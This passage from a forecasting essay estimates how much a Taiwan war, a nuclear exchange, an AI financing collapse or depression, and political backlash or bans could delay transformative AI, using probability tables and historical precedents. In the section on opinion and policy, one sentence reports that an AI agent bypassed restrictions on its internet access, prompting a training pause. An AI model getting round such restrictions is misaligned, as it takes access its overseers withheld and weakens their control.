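The first input is the chance of a war or blockade that stops most of Taiwan's chip exports, assumed to be 1.5–4.5% a year for the ten years from 2027. Over the decade, that comes to 14–36%. The bottom of that range is consistent with the analysts' "low", and the top is closer to the prediction markets' estimates. The calculation counts no new wars after the ten years, on the assumption that enough production will have moved abroad. The table gives the chance that such a war comes before transformative AI, for three AI arrival rates.

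| Arrival rate of transformative AI | Median wait without a war | War first, at 1.5% a year | War first, at 4.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 17 years | 12% | 30% |
| 8% a year | 9 years | 10% | 26% |
| 15% a year | 5 years | 7% | 20% |

The results run from 7% to 30%, and 10–25% is a reasonable working range. That range should be somewhat higher if Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right that progress in AI will itself provoke China.

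The length of the delay is harder to capture in a single range because a short blockade and a regional war are so different. These weights are rough judgments.

| What happens | Share of cases | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's plants survive and restart | 30% | 6 months |
| Taiwan's plants are gone, but the rest of the industry rebuilds | 50% | 3 years |
| The war spreads, or vital know-how is lost | 15% | 10 years |
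| Something keeps preventing recovery | 5% | 25 years |

The typical delay is three years and the average is 4.4. The two rarest cases make up a fifth of the total probability but contribute more than 60% of the average. Multiplied by the chance of war, the average delay adds about 5 to 13 months to the mean arrival date of transformative AI. The probability that a war starts early enough and delays transformative AI by decades is only about 1%.

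The chance that a war over Taiwan would permanently prevent transformative AI is very small, and surely below 1% if no nuclear weapons are used. Nearly everyone who understands AI would survive, as would the companies that make chipmaking tools and a good part of the chip industry, and both governments would have stronger military reasons to resume AI development. Something else would have to stop it permanently, such as a peace settlement that banned AI everywhere and never lapsed. Even if the chance were 1%, a 25% chance of war would add only 0.25 percentage points to the probability that transformative AI never arrives.

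### If the war went nuclear

The risk of nuclear war has to be estimated separately, because Bloomberg's war scenario assumes that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. Bloomberg warns that a real war would carry significant risks of both, but gives no probability. The danger depends largely on whether the United States fights at all. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* cites a Metaculus forecast of a 65% chance that it would respond militarily to an invasion. The war could also escalate if the United States bombed chip factories on the Chinese mainland. Sosis wonders whether it could do so without a nuclear response, and doesn't know whether China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

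Besides cutting off Taiwan's chips, a large nuclear exchange could destroy the cities where AI researchers live and the power grids and trade that every chip factory needs. Recovery might take a century or more. But humanity would probably survive, as Bostrom argues, so most such exchanges would still delay advanced AI rather than prevent it.

If, for example, 2% of wars over Taiwan led to a nuclear exchange that set AI back by 100 years, those cases alone would add two years to the average delay. A forecaster who included them in the general estimate would overstate the likely delay from an ordinary war over Taiwan by almost half.

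## A long depression

People use "crash" for three events that would affect AI very differently. AI share prices can fall. Lenders and investors can stop funding AI while the rest of the economy carries on. Or the whole economy can fall into a depression that lasts many years.

### Falling shares and failing economies

AI shares are already falling. On 25 November 2026 an index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Anthropic, which had gone public the week before, traded as much as 11% below its offer price.

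A low share price hurts a developer mainly when it needs to raise money, and the biggest spenders have barely cut back so far. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined plans for the full year had slipped only slightly, to $720–740 billion. But these figures date from October, before the heaviest selling, so a substantial cut could still follow.

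Shares can also stay low for decades without a depression. Japan's main share index took 34 years to regain its 1989 peak, yet the country's economy grew, though slowly, for most of that time.

*Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions* (Robert Barro and José Ursúa, 2009) measures how often the two occur together, using records for 25 countries going back more than a century. When shares lost at least a quarter of their value in peacetime, there was about a 20% chance that output or consumption would fall by at least 10%, and a 3% chance that it would fall by at least 25%. These were falls in whole stock markets, so a fall confined mostly to AI companies should be less dangerous.

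*IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports an IMF scenario in which a sharp drop in AI investment leaves world output 1.1% lower and American output 1.8% lower by 2028. An IMF official thought even this was unlikely to amount to a global recession. By comparison, American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

The scenario could be too mild. AI investment has been offsetting the drag from a war in the Middle East, and the IMF warns that weaker AI investment would remove that support while also hurting shares and credit (*International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, The Irish Times, 2026). Still, something else would have to go badly wrong for an AI bust to cause a depression like that of the 1930s.

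### How developers pay for AI

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), which run enormous data centers. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (April 2026) reproduced Morgan Stanley's estimate of how the industry would pay for $2.9 trillion of data centers through 2028.

| Source of money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | $1,400 billion | 48% |
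| Private credit (loans from funds instead of banks) | $800 billion | 28% |
| Private equity, venture capital and other investors | $350 billion | 12% |
| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | 7% |
| Bonds backed by data centers or their income | $150 billion | 5% |

The July 2025 estimate already looks too low for borrowing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 alone, which exceeds the table's figure for corporate bonds over the whole period.

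Specialist data-center companies would probably be the first to lose access to borrowing. These "neoclouds" rent out AI chips and have no income from a search engine or online shop to fall back on. In late November, investors were demanding a yield of almost 18% to hold bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest, which makes new borrowing close to unaffordable. The cost of insuring debt against default had reached a record for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet, as Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports. Some private credit funds have become choosier about data-center deals, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

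The AI labs would be next, because a lab that spends more than it earns depends on investors staying optimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised more than $100 billion of venture capital by June, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza*. Anthropic then expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter, enough to cover the cost of training and running its models, at least temporarily. OpenAI has fallen behind its fourth-quarter revenue targets, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, relayed by Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

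Many of these companies also finance each other. According to a Swedish news report, Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*, the IMF found 14 such deals since 2023. Investors, mostly hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt, in return for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If one of the weaker companies fails, its backer can lose its investment and a large customer at once.

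Hyperscalers' bonds are safer, but demand for them is weakening. CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026) reports that orders fell from nearly five times the value of the bonds on offer in February to less than twice by July. The market was still open in early November, when Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise over $131 billion more in debt and equity within a week, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

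Some of the debt is hard to see. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describes "shadow borrowing", in which a separate company borrows to build a data center and a hyperscaler takes on obligations much like debt. Banks also lend to these companies, so trouble could spread to the banks.

The hyperscalers' cash flow should last longest. Goldman Sachs expects them to spend about $750 billion in 2026 and borrow about a third of that amount, against operating cash flow of $778 billion. If lenders refused to fund AI at all and nothing else changed, the hyperscalers could still spend about $500 billion, a little more than the roughly $448 billion that GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026) reports for 2025.

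A depression would be worse because it would reduce the hyperscalers' cash flow. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and American advertising spending fell by more than half between 1929 and 1933. Bank of America expects capital spending to use around 90% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow this year, up from 65% last year, which would leave less to absorb a fall in revenue.

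Officials became more worried during 2026. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) called the risks to financial stability moderate. By July, a BIS economist was warning that "the larger the boom, the deeper the eventual bust", according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. These warnings concern the financial system and do not estimate how a bust would affect AI research.

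### Why investors leave

If investors withdrew from AI, the delay to transformative AI would depend partly on why they left. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that in October the IMF saw growing evidence that AI capabilities may need less investment than people expected. Cheap models have already scared investors more than once. For example, Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) recounts that AI shares fell in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a low-cost model. If investors leave because AI has become cheap to build, developers will have less money but also need less, and the delay could be close to zero.

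Investors might instead leave because AI turns out to be less capable than they hoped. In that case, transformative AI was further away than people thought. The forecaster should move the baseline later rather than attribute the whole wait to the bust, because much of it would have happened anyway.

The clearest setback is a shortage of money unrelated to AI's prospects, such as a government debt crisis that raises interest rates everywhere. Good projects would then lose funding along with bad ones.

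### Research in the 1930s

The Great Depression is the obvious test of whether technical progress can survive a long slump. American patent applications fell 37%, from about 90,000 in 1929 to about 57,000 in 1933, and had recovered only to about 64,000 by 1939.

The economic historian Alexander Field calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the 20th century. He measures this by growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that isn't explained by more workers or capital. In the American private economy outside farming, he found that it averaged about 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0% from 1919 to 1929 and 1.9% from 1948 to 1973.

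The two sets of figures can both be right. Patent applications partly reflect how many people can afford to file them, and independent inventors had little money in the 1930s. But corporate research grew. American manufacturers employed about 6,000 scientists and engineers in their laboratories in 1927, about 11,000 in 1933 and nearly 28,000 in 1940. DuPont began the research that led to nylon around the start of the Depression and was selling nylon stockings by 1940.

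Field's productivity figures also include progress that didn't come from laboratories. Manufacturers were still learning to use electricity well, and governments were building roads that made trucking more productive. The number of laboratory staff is therefore a better guide to how a depression would affect AI research than these figures are, and that number rose even in the worst years.

The comparison is weakest on money, because a 1930s laboratory needed salaries and some glassware, while frontier AI needs data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars. *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas, 2014) found that companies with research laboratories produced fewer and less important patents where local banks were in trouble, particularly in capital-intensive industries. The overall damage was modest because many research companies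 were in places with healthier banks or needed little capital. AI looks much more like the industries that suffered, so although the 1930s are good evidence that research would continue, they are poor evidence that giant training runs would.

### How long economies take to recover

*Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, measured how long countries took to regain their pre-crisis income per person after 100 banking crises. The average was about eight years and the median about six and a half. In 45% of cases, the economy started to recover and then shrank again. The United States took ten years after 1929, and Peru took about 25 after its crisis of 1983.

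These waits last until people are as rich as before, but investment usually restarts earlier, once the economy stops shrinking. Peru had terrorism and hyperinflation on top of a banking crisis, while the rest of the world kept growing. For a worldwide slump to hold incomes down for 25 years, most large economies would have to suffer luck or policies as bad as Peru's.

### The telecom crash

The telecom crash of 2000–2002 is the best precedent for one industry losing its financing. Telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fiber-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Only a few percent of the new fiber was in use when lenders lost confidence. Investment by American telecom companies fell by more than half, and WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

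The cables stayed in the ground after the crash. Global Crossing had spent more than $10 billion building a worldwide network, and after its bankruptcy a new owner bought control for $250 million. Internet traffic kept growing quickly throughout the crash. By about 2005 Google was buying up unused fiber, and the cheap capacity later carried video streaming and cloud computing. Investors lost a fortune, but the crash did little to delay the internet, and the excess capacity may have sped up some later developments.

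The comparison with fiber calls for caution, partly because chips don't last for decades as fiber does. Cheap fiber was also enough for the services people wanted in 2005, while transformative AI may need far more computing power than any bankrupt company could sell.

### Earlier collapses in AI funding

AI research has lost its funding twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for Britain's research council, after which the government ended most support for the field outside a few universities. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also cut back. Funding returned in the early 1980s, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious program to build intelligent computers. In 1983 Britain launched a £350 million program in advanced computing, and DARPA planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years.

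The next collapse began in 1987, when the market for specialized AI computers failed because ordinary workstations had become good enough. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and Japan's program ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Investors returned in large numbers only after 2012, when a neural network trained on two graphics cards won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

A shortage of AI funding doesn't explain most of the wait from 1987 to 2012, which on the most pessimistic reading shows that AI can be delayed by a quarter of a century. Researchers published many of the key ideas during those years, but they needed faster chips, which the video game industry eventually paid for. The wait would probably have been nearly as long even if funding had never stopped.

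In both collapses, funders gave up because AI had disappointed them, not because of a depression. They came back in the early 1980s because they feared a foreign rival.

### Could a depression stop AI for decades?

For a depression to stop progress toward transformative AI for decades, four things would have to be true, and remain true together:

1. Private finance for AI dries up in every important country.
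2. Governments don't replace it.
3. Chips and know-how decay until nobody can restart easily.
4. Investors stay away even after the economy recovers.

The first is possible for a few years but seems unlikely to last for decades, because countries don't all suffer equally or recover together. Even in the 1930s, Japan was growing again within a few years, and the Soviet Union was industrializing rapidly, though its people suffered terribly. China's leading AI companies now have their own sources of funding, including the state, and more experience than American companies in working with limited computing power.

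Governments would have less room to help than in past crises because, as the Bank of England notes, rising public debt reduces their capacity to respond to shocks. But keeping AI research going would cost much less than sustaining the investment boom. The Apollo program took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, about a sixth of what four companies plan to spend in 2026. A government that thought its rival was about to build decisive military AI would surely find that much even in a depression, just as most of the great powers found the money to rearm in the 1930s.

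The third condition is more plausible for chips than for people. The IMF warns that advanced chips could become obsolete within two years, while hyperscalers' accounts imply an average life of about seven years for their equipment as a whole. But chips become obsolete when better ones arrive, so if a depression slowed that progress, the old chips would stay useful until they broke.

Developers could also buy fewer chips than they do today without losing computing power. Suppose a developer's stock of computing power grows 2.2-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, which means it buys 1.2 times its original stock. If chips last five years, it then needs to replace about a fifth of the new total each year, or 0.44 times the original stock. Purchases could therefore fall by more than 60% before its computing power began to shrink. If chips lasted only two years, a cut of about 10%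 would be enough to shrink it.

Bankrupt companies' chips would also remain available. Whoever bought them at a tenth of the original price could make money by running existing models, even while charging prices that had ruined the previous owner. Richer AI companies could buy them for research. The data centers' buildings and power supplies would be worth even more in the long run, because a new connection to the electricity grid can take two to seven years. These sales would help the surviving developers but would not add to the world's total computing power.

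The chip industry has survived bad slumps. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 and were above their old peak by 2004. A depression would last longer, and some specialized suppliers might close, but phones, cars and weapons would still need chips.

Russia after 1990 is a better example of know-how decaying. Its economy shrank by about 40%, spending on research fell by even more, and many of its best scientists left for other countries or other work. Russian science has never fully regained its old position. But many of those who left continued their research abroad, which would be much harder if every country were in the same trouble. A worldwide depression could scatter AI researchers into other jobs for a decade, but their papers, programs and trained models would remain, and a new generation could learn the field from them much faster than the first generation developed it.

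The fourth condition seems the least likely. AI recovered from two funding collapses when it had few useful products. Customers now pay billions of dollars a quarter for it, and a depression would give employers a strong reason to look for cheaper ways to get work done. Public anger at AI companies could hold back investment for longer, but that would be a political obstacle that an economic recovery wouldn't remove.

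A depression could also cause a long delay by permanently slowing the growth of computing power without stopping it. Computing power has grown so fast partly because companies have spent a rising share of their cash on it. After a depression, they might increase that spending only as fast as the economy grows, and a hundredfold increase in computing power could then take decades instead of a few years. This is probably the best argument that a depression could delay AI by decades. But spending can't outgrow the economy forever even in good times, so a careful baseline forecast already includes some of this slowdown, and only the rest counts as a delay.

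### Estimating the chance and the delay

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* assumes one severe depression every 200 years, or 0.5% a year. That is a reasonable low estimate if only the 1930s count. Including the long slump of the 1870s and allowing for today's heavy debts might raise the rate to 1.5%. If transformative AI arrives at a rate of 8% a year, the chance that a depression comes first is 6–16%. That chance is 3–9% if the arrival rate is 15%, and 11–27% if it is 4%. A working range of 5–15% seems about right.

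A withdrawal of finance from AI alone is much more likely. Many large infrastructure booms have ended this way, including Britain's railway boom in the 1840s, and the neoclouds' borrowing costs suggest that a withdrawal may already be starting. If the chance of one is 3–8% a year, it would come before transformative AI in 27–50% of cases.

| Event | Chance it comes before transformative AI | Likely delay | Permanent share |
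|---|---|---|---|
| AI share prices fall, but funding continues | Already happening | A few months at most | None |
| Finance withdraws from AI alone | 25–50% | 6 months to 4 years | Below 0.1% |
| The whole economy is depressed for many years | 5–15% | 2–10 years | Below 0.5% |

The delay estimates are judgments. Most are shorter than the slumps themselves because existing chips would keep working. The rows overlap, since a depression would almost certainly cause AI funding to collapse, so adding up the delays would double-count some of them. A depression caused by a war over Taiwan is counted under the war.

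If a depression would delay transformative AI by five or six years on average, the risk of one pushes back the mean arrival date by roughly 3 to 10 months. Perhaps one depression in 20 would cause a delay of 20 years or more, which puts the overall chance of such a delay at 0.25–0.75%.

A depression would almost always have to combine with something else to delay advanced AI by decades, most likely a war that destroys chip factories while nobody can afford to replace them, or government bans on the technology in response to the slump. A depression alone could cause such a delay only if computing power grew very slowly for a generation after the economy recovered, and if transformative AI needed far more of it than developers already had.

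## A public or political backlash

A backlash might bar developers from building transformative AI even if they had the chips and money to do it. Developers would still be free to build it after a war or a depression, though they might lack the chips or the money.

People use "backlash" for anything from a town refusing a data center to a worldwide ban. Most of the backlash so far could delay transformative AI by months at most.

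### What it would take to lose decades

A backlash could delay advanced AI by decades only if it led to restrictions that bound every state able to build frontier AI, covered research as well as use, and survived changes of government.

If a backlash missed even one capable state, work would continue there, though perhaps more slowly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and makes about four-fifths of its early progress by copying the leader. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from an automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader permanently bans further work once it has the automated coder, and the follower carries on, Gan's equations imply that the follower reaches the same goal after about 48 months, because it soon has nothing left to copy. A permanent ban in the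 leading country alone would therefore delay such AI by about two and a half years. The numbers are illustrative, but they would have to be very different to produce a delay of decades.

A ban on using AI would also not be enough to delay AI by decades. Transformative AI arrives when it can do the work cheaply enough, whether or not hospitals and law firms are allowed to buy it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a median estimate of ten years for AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs to actually do half of them. He attributes almost all of the chance of a longer wait to regulation. Such a wait would matter a great deal to workers, but it would delay the arrival of transformative AI only by reducing developers' income.

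A 20-year ban that began in 2029 would have to outlast five American presidential elections. If each winner had an 80% chance of keeping it, it would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving all five. China's leaders could also drop it at any time.

### Four instruments, ranked by reach

| Instrument | Who it binds | Covers research? | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local refusal of data centers | Builders in one town, county or state | No | Up to a year |
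| Licensing and liability | Developers doing business in one country or bloc | Sometimes | Months to a few years |
| National moratorium | Everyone in one country | Often | 1–4 years |
| International agreement | All the leading states, if they all join | If the parties choose | Months to several decades |

The estimates of delay are judgments. Local refusals to allow new data centers would delay advanced AI the least, because developers can build in another state or abroad while their existing data centers keep running.

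Licensing rules allow a company to build or sell a system once the system meets a standard. Bostrom thinks licensing might in theory be better than a ban, but that regulators would find it hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough. The effect on the arrival date depends on whether anyone can meet the standard. A license that requires proof of safety nobody knows how to provide is a moratorium in practice. Liability rules, which make developers pay for the harm they cause, raise the cost of AI without forbidding anything, so rich companies would probably continue.

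A national moratorium can stop all private AI work in a country. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI development into the military. A forecaster should count transformative AI no matter who builds it. Bostrom also thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if cautious officials impose it for practical reasons than if a mass movement makes the idea of superintelligence shameful.

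Only an international agreement could bind every capable state. Bostrom considers it the measure most likely to lead countries to abandon advanced AI permanently, because strict worldwide enforcement would leave nowhere for the work to continue. He argues that competition normally prevents endless postponement, but might not if one country dominated or an international body were largely free to decide the timing.

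An agreement can also come too late to delay transformative AI. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Transformative AI would probably exist by the time the pause began, so the five-year pause would delay superintelligence instead. Only slower progress before 2035 could delay transformative AI.

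### Opinion and policy in late 2026

Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while only about half say the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer say it of competing with China.

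The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes another poll, in which 57% called AI bad for society and a third saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction. People under 30 were the most negative, with 65% calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. If younger people keep these views as they age, a ban could become easier to defend. But half of all respondents said AI was good for them personally, so a ban would threaten something they value. Neither poll shows that most people want to stop AI research.

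Voters have been much more decisive about data centers. On November 3, they backed new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of these limits are modest. Some apply only to projects above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a set period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects approved projects. One of the strictest is a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says that all ten states voted for bans, but the article counts at least six localities that specifically banned construction.

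States have begun to act too. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that in July New York halted new data centers above 50 megawatts for up to a year while it writes energy and environmental rules. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that bills to restrict construction have appeared in 14 state legislatures, and that Maine's legislators approved a moratorium but the governor vetoed it.

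The biggest claim comes from a weak source, Pravda.ru's *Texas and Georgia governors-elect to pause new data center construction*, which draws partly on CBS News. It says both incoming governors promised a pause, and quotes an analyst who expects Texas to have 25–30% of the data-center capacity due by 2030. Suppose this is true and developers, unable to find other sites, have 30% less computing power than planned at every future date. If their computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, they would be only about five months behind schedule. Losing half of the planned computing power would put them less than a year behind.

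These votes are also weak evidence of opposition to AI itself. People who object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills might accept a data center that pays for its own power or is in another state.

Developers have paused some work themselves. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks over the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

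A pause of a few weeks by one developer shouldn't change a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. It delays that developer by a few weeks at most, and the world by less, because competitors keep working. Bostrom calls a leader's voluntary pause self-limiting because it expires when somebody catches up. Today's leads last only a few months. To shift a forecast by even one year, a pause would have to stop every leading developer for at least that long. A series of short pauses could add up to that, but only if the developers paused together.

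Some company leaders are now asking for a general slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes one because he thinks it would give China an advantage. The Czech news report *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* (iDNES.cz) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that he is determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence, although some Republican candidates distanced themselves from his policy before the election. The United States therefore seems unlikely to seek a worldwide halt before a new president takes office in January 2029, unless an AI disaster changes Trump's mind.

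### How earlier halts ended

In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, mainly because people hated the sonic booms. The ban lasted until June 2025, when President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal it. By then engineers had shown that an aircraft could fly slightly faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, and startups wanted to sell such aircraft. The ban had never covered research, military aircraft or flights over the sea. Concorde crossed the Atlantic for 27 years without making supersonic travel common, so cost, as well as the law, held the technology back.

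The US government licensed no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although no law banned them. Demand for electricity had slowed, costs and interest rates had risen, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened the public. Utilities sought to build reactors again after Congress offered subsidies in 2005 and climate change made low-carbon power more attractive. France built most of its reactors during the gap in American licensing.

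Psychiatrists studied LSD and similar drugs widely in the 1950s and 1960s. Congress put the drugs in the most restrictive legal category in 1970, a United Nations treaty followed in 1971, and clinical research almost stopped. It restarted in the United States in 1990, when a psychiatrist obtained permission to give volunteers DMT, a fast-acting hallucinogen. Officials had become willing to approve a careful study under the same law. This is the closest of the three cases to a worldwide agreement, and it suggests that research can resume long before anyone repeals a ban.

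Other refusals still hold. Austria finished building a nuclear power plant, but its voters narrowly rejected opening it in 1978, and the country still has no nuclear power. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, many countries quickly moved to ban human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a human baby. But countries can also sign a treaty and continue the work in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it ran an enormous biological weapons program after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons.

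Estimates of how long a halt lasts depend largely on which cases are counted. The three halts that ended lasted 52, 34 and 20 years. Three endings in 106 years is a rate of about 2.8% a year, which implies an average length of 35 years. But counting only halts that ended makes halts look shorter than they are. Adding two that have not ended, Austria's 48 years without nuclear power and the 29 years without human cloning, lowers the rate to 1.6% and raises the average to 61 years.

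Adding two short halts, which are easy to forget, raises the rate to 2.7% a year. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) for about seven months in 1974 and 1975. From 2014 to 2017, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.

A list of the bans in force today has a different bias. It overrepresents long bans, because they are more likely than short ones to be in force on any given day. If new bans begin at a steady pace and each has a 3% chance of repeal every year, the average ban lasts 33 years, but the average ban in force today will last 67 years from start to finish.

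Seven cases are too few to give a precise rate. None of these technologies offered as much money or military power as AI does, which is a reason to expect governments to lift a ban on AI sooner. But some people fear that AI might kill everyone, as few did with supersonic airliners, and that fear could make a ban last longer.

### How long a ban would last

A ban with a constant 3% chance of repeal each year would last about 33 years on average, and it would be certain to end eventually because the yearly chances add up without limit. But the chance of repeal might shrink as people get used to the ban, companies that would have lobbied against it close, and an agency grows up whose staff depend on it.

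| Yearly chance of repeal | Median length | Still in force after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Never lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, constant | 23 years | 55% | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| 5%, shrinking by 5% a year | 24 years | 53% | 40% | 37% | 37% |
| 5%, shrinking by 1% a year | 15 years | 40% | 14% | 4% | 0.7% |

In the second row, the yearly chances add up to 5%/5%, or 1, so the share of bans never lifted is *e*⁻¹, or 37%. In the third row, they add up to 5, so the share is *e*⁻⁵, or under 1%.

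The first two rows are almost identical for the first 20 years, even though bans of one kind always end and more than a third of the other kind last forever. A historian who watched a hundred of each for those 20 years could hardly tell them apart. We can therefore learn much more from historical cases about how long a ban typically lasts than about its chance of being permanent.

A falling repeal rate across many bans doesn't prove that any of them is becoming entrenched. If half of all bans have a 10% yearly chance of repeal and half have 2%, governments will lift most of the fragile ones first. The average rate among the remaining bans will then fall from 6% toward 2%, even though each ban's own chance of repeal stays the same and every ban eventually ends.

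A law's terms also affect the repeal rate. New York's pause ends within a year unless extended, so its supporters have to win again to keep it. The Kansas measure lasts ten years, so its opponents would have to win a repeal to end it sooner. A treaty of unlimited duration would stay in force until its opponents ended it.

A worldwide ban has the extra weakness that any capable country could break it. If five countries each had an independent 3% chance of leaving each year, the first would leave after 6.7 years on average. But their decisions wouldn't be independent, since the others could threaten sanctions or worse, and shared fear might keep them all in the treaty. The average time before the first country left a well-enforced treaty is therefore probably between 7 and 33 years.

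### Why the delay differs from the length of the ban

A ban can delay advanced AI by less time than the ban lasts if chips and ideas keep accumulating. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 11 each year.

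Suppose a ban lasts ten years and begins when advanced AI is ten years of work away. If only hardware keeps improving during the ban, effective compute grows as much as it would in about 20 months of normal progress, so the delay is a little over eight years. If algorithms also improve at their old rate, it grows as much as it would in about six normal years, and the delay is less than four. The second estimate is optimistic about algorithmic progress, because researchers would struggle to keep up that pace without large experiments.

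Gan's model allows faster catch-up. In it, computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, and research speed doubles every year. If the leader pauses for 36 months at the automated coder milestone, the remaining work takes 3.6 months after the restart instead of 18. The final milestone arrives in month 39.6, so the three-year pause delays it by about 21.6 months.

But catch-up can't save more time than the remaining work would have taken without a pause. In Gan's example, only 18 months of work remained, so a 20-year pause would still cause a delay of at least 18.5 years. Catch-up can therefore recover much of the time lost to a short pause late in development, but little of a delay lasting decades.

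Growing stocks of chips also make an agreement harder to keep. At the start of the pause in Gan's main example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it secretly resumed work. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it would have more computing power. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond, and both countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter it. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

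If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until at least month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, or if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, the agreement isn't worth starting. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates don't forecast how long a real treaty would last. The general argument, that a pause that lets computing power grow becomes harder to police each year, is more convincing. An agreement that lasted for decades would therefore probably have to limit chips as well, which would also remove most of the catch-up.

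Alexander doubts that a complete stop could hold even then, because advanced AI would eventually become easy enough for small groups outside American and Chinese control to build. He prefers a monitored slowdown, with time to test each generation of models, and thinks a good one could delay advanced AI by 20 to 50 years.

The delay can also outlast the ban. After the 34-year gap in reactor licenses, the first new American reactor took 11 years to start commercial operation, about seven years longer than planned, and its designer went bankrupt during that time. Builders and suppliers had to relearn skills the industry had lost. A long ban on AI could likewise send researchers into other fields and put specialized chip suppliers out of business. Some chip factories might then take years to rebuild, as they would after a war over Taiwan. Investors would also want some assurance that the ban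 wouldn't return.

Decay like this is most likely under a broad ban, because under a narrow one the chips would still sell and the engineers would still have work.

### The three inputs

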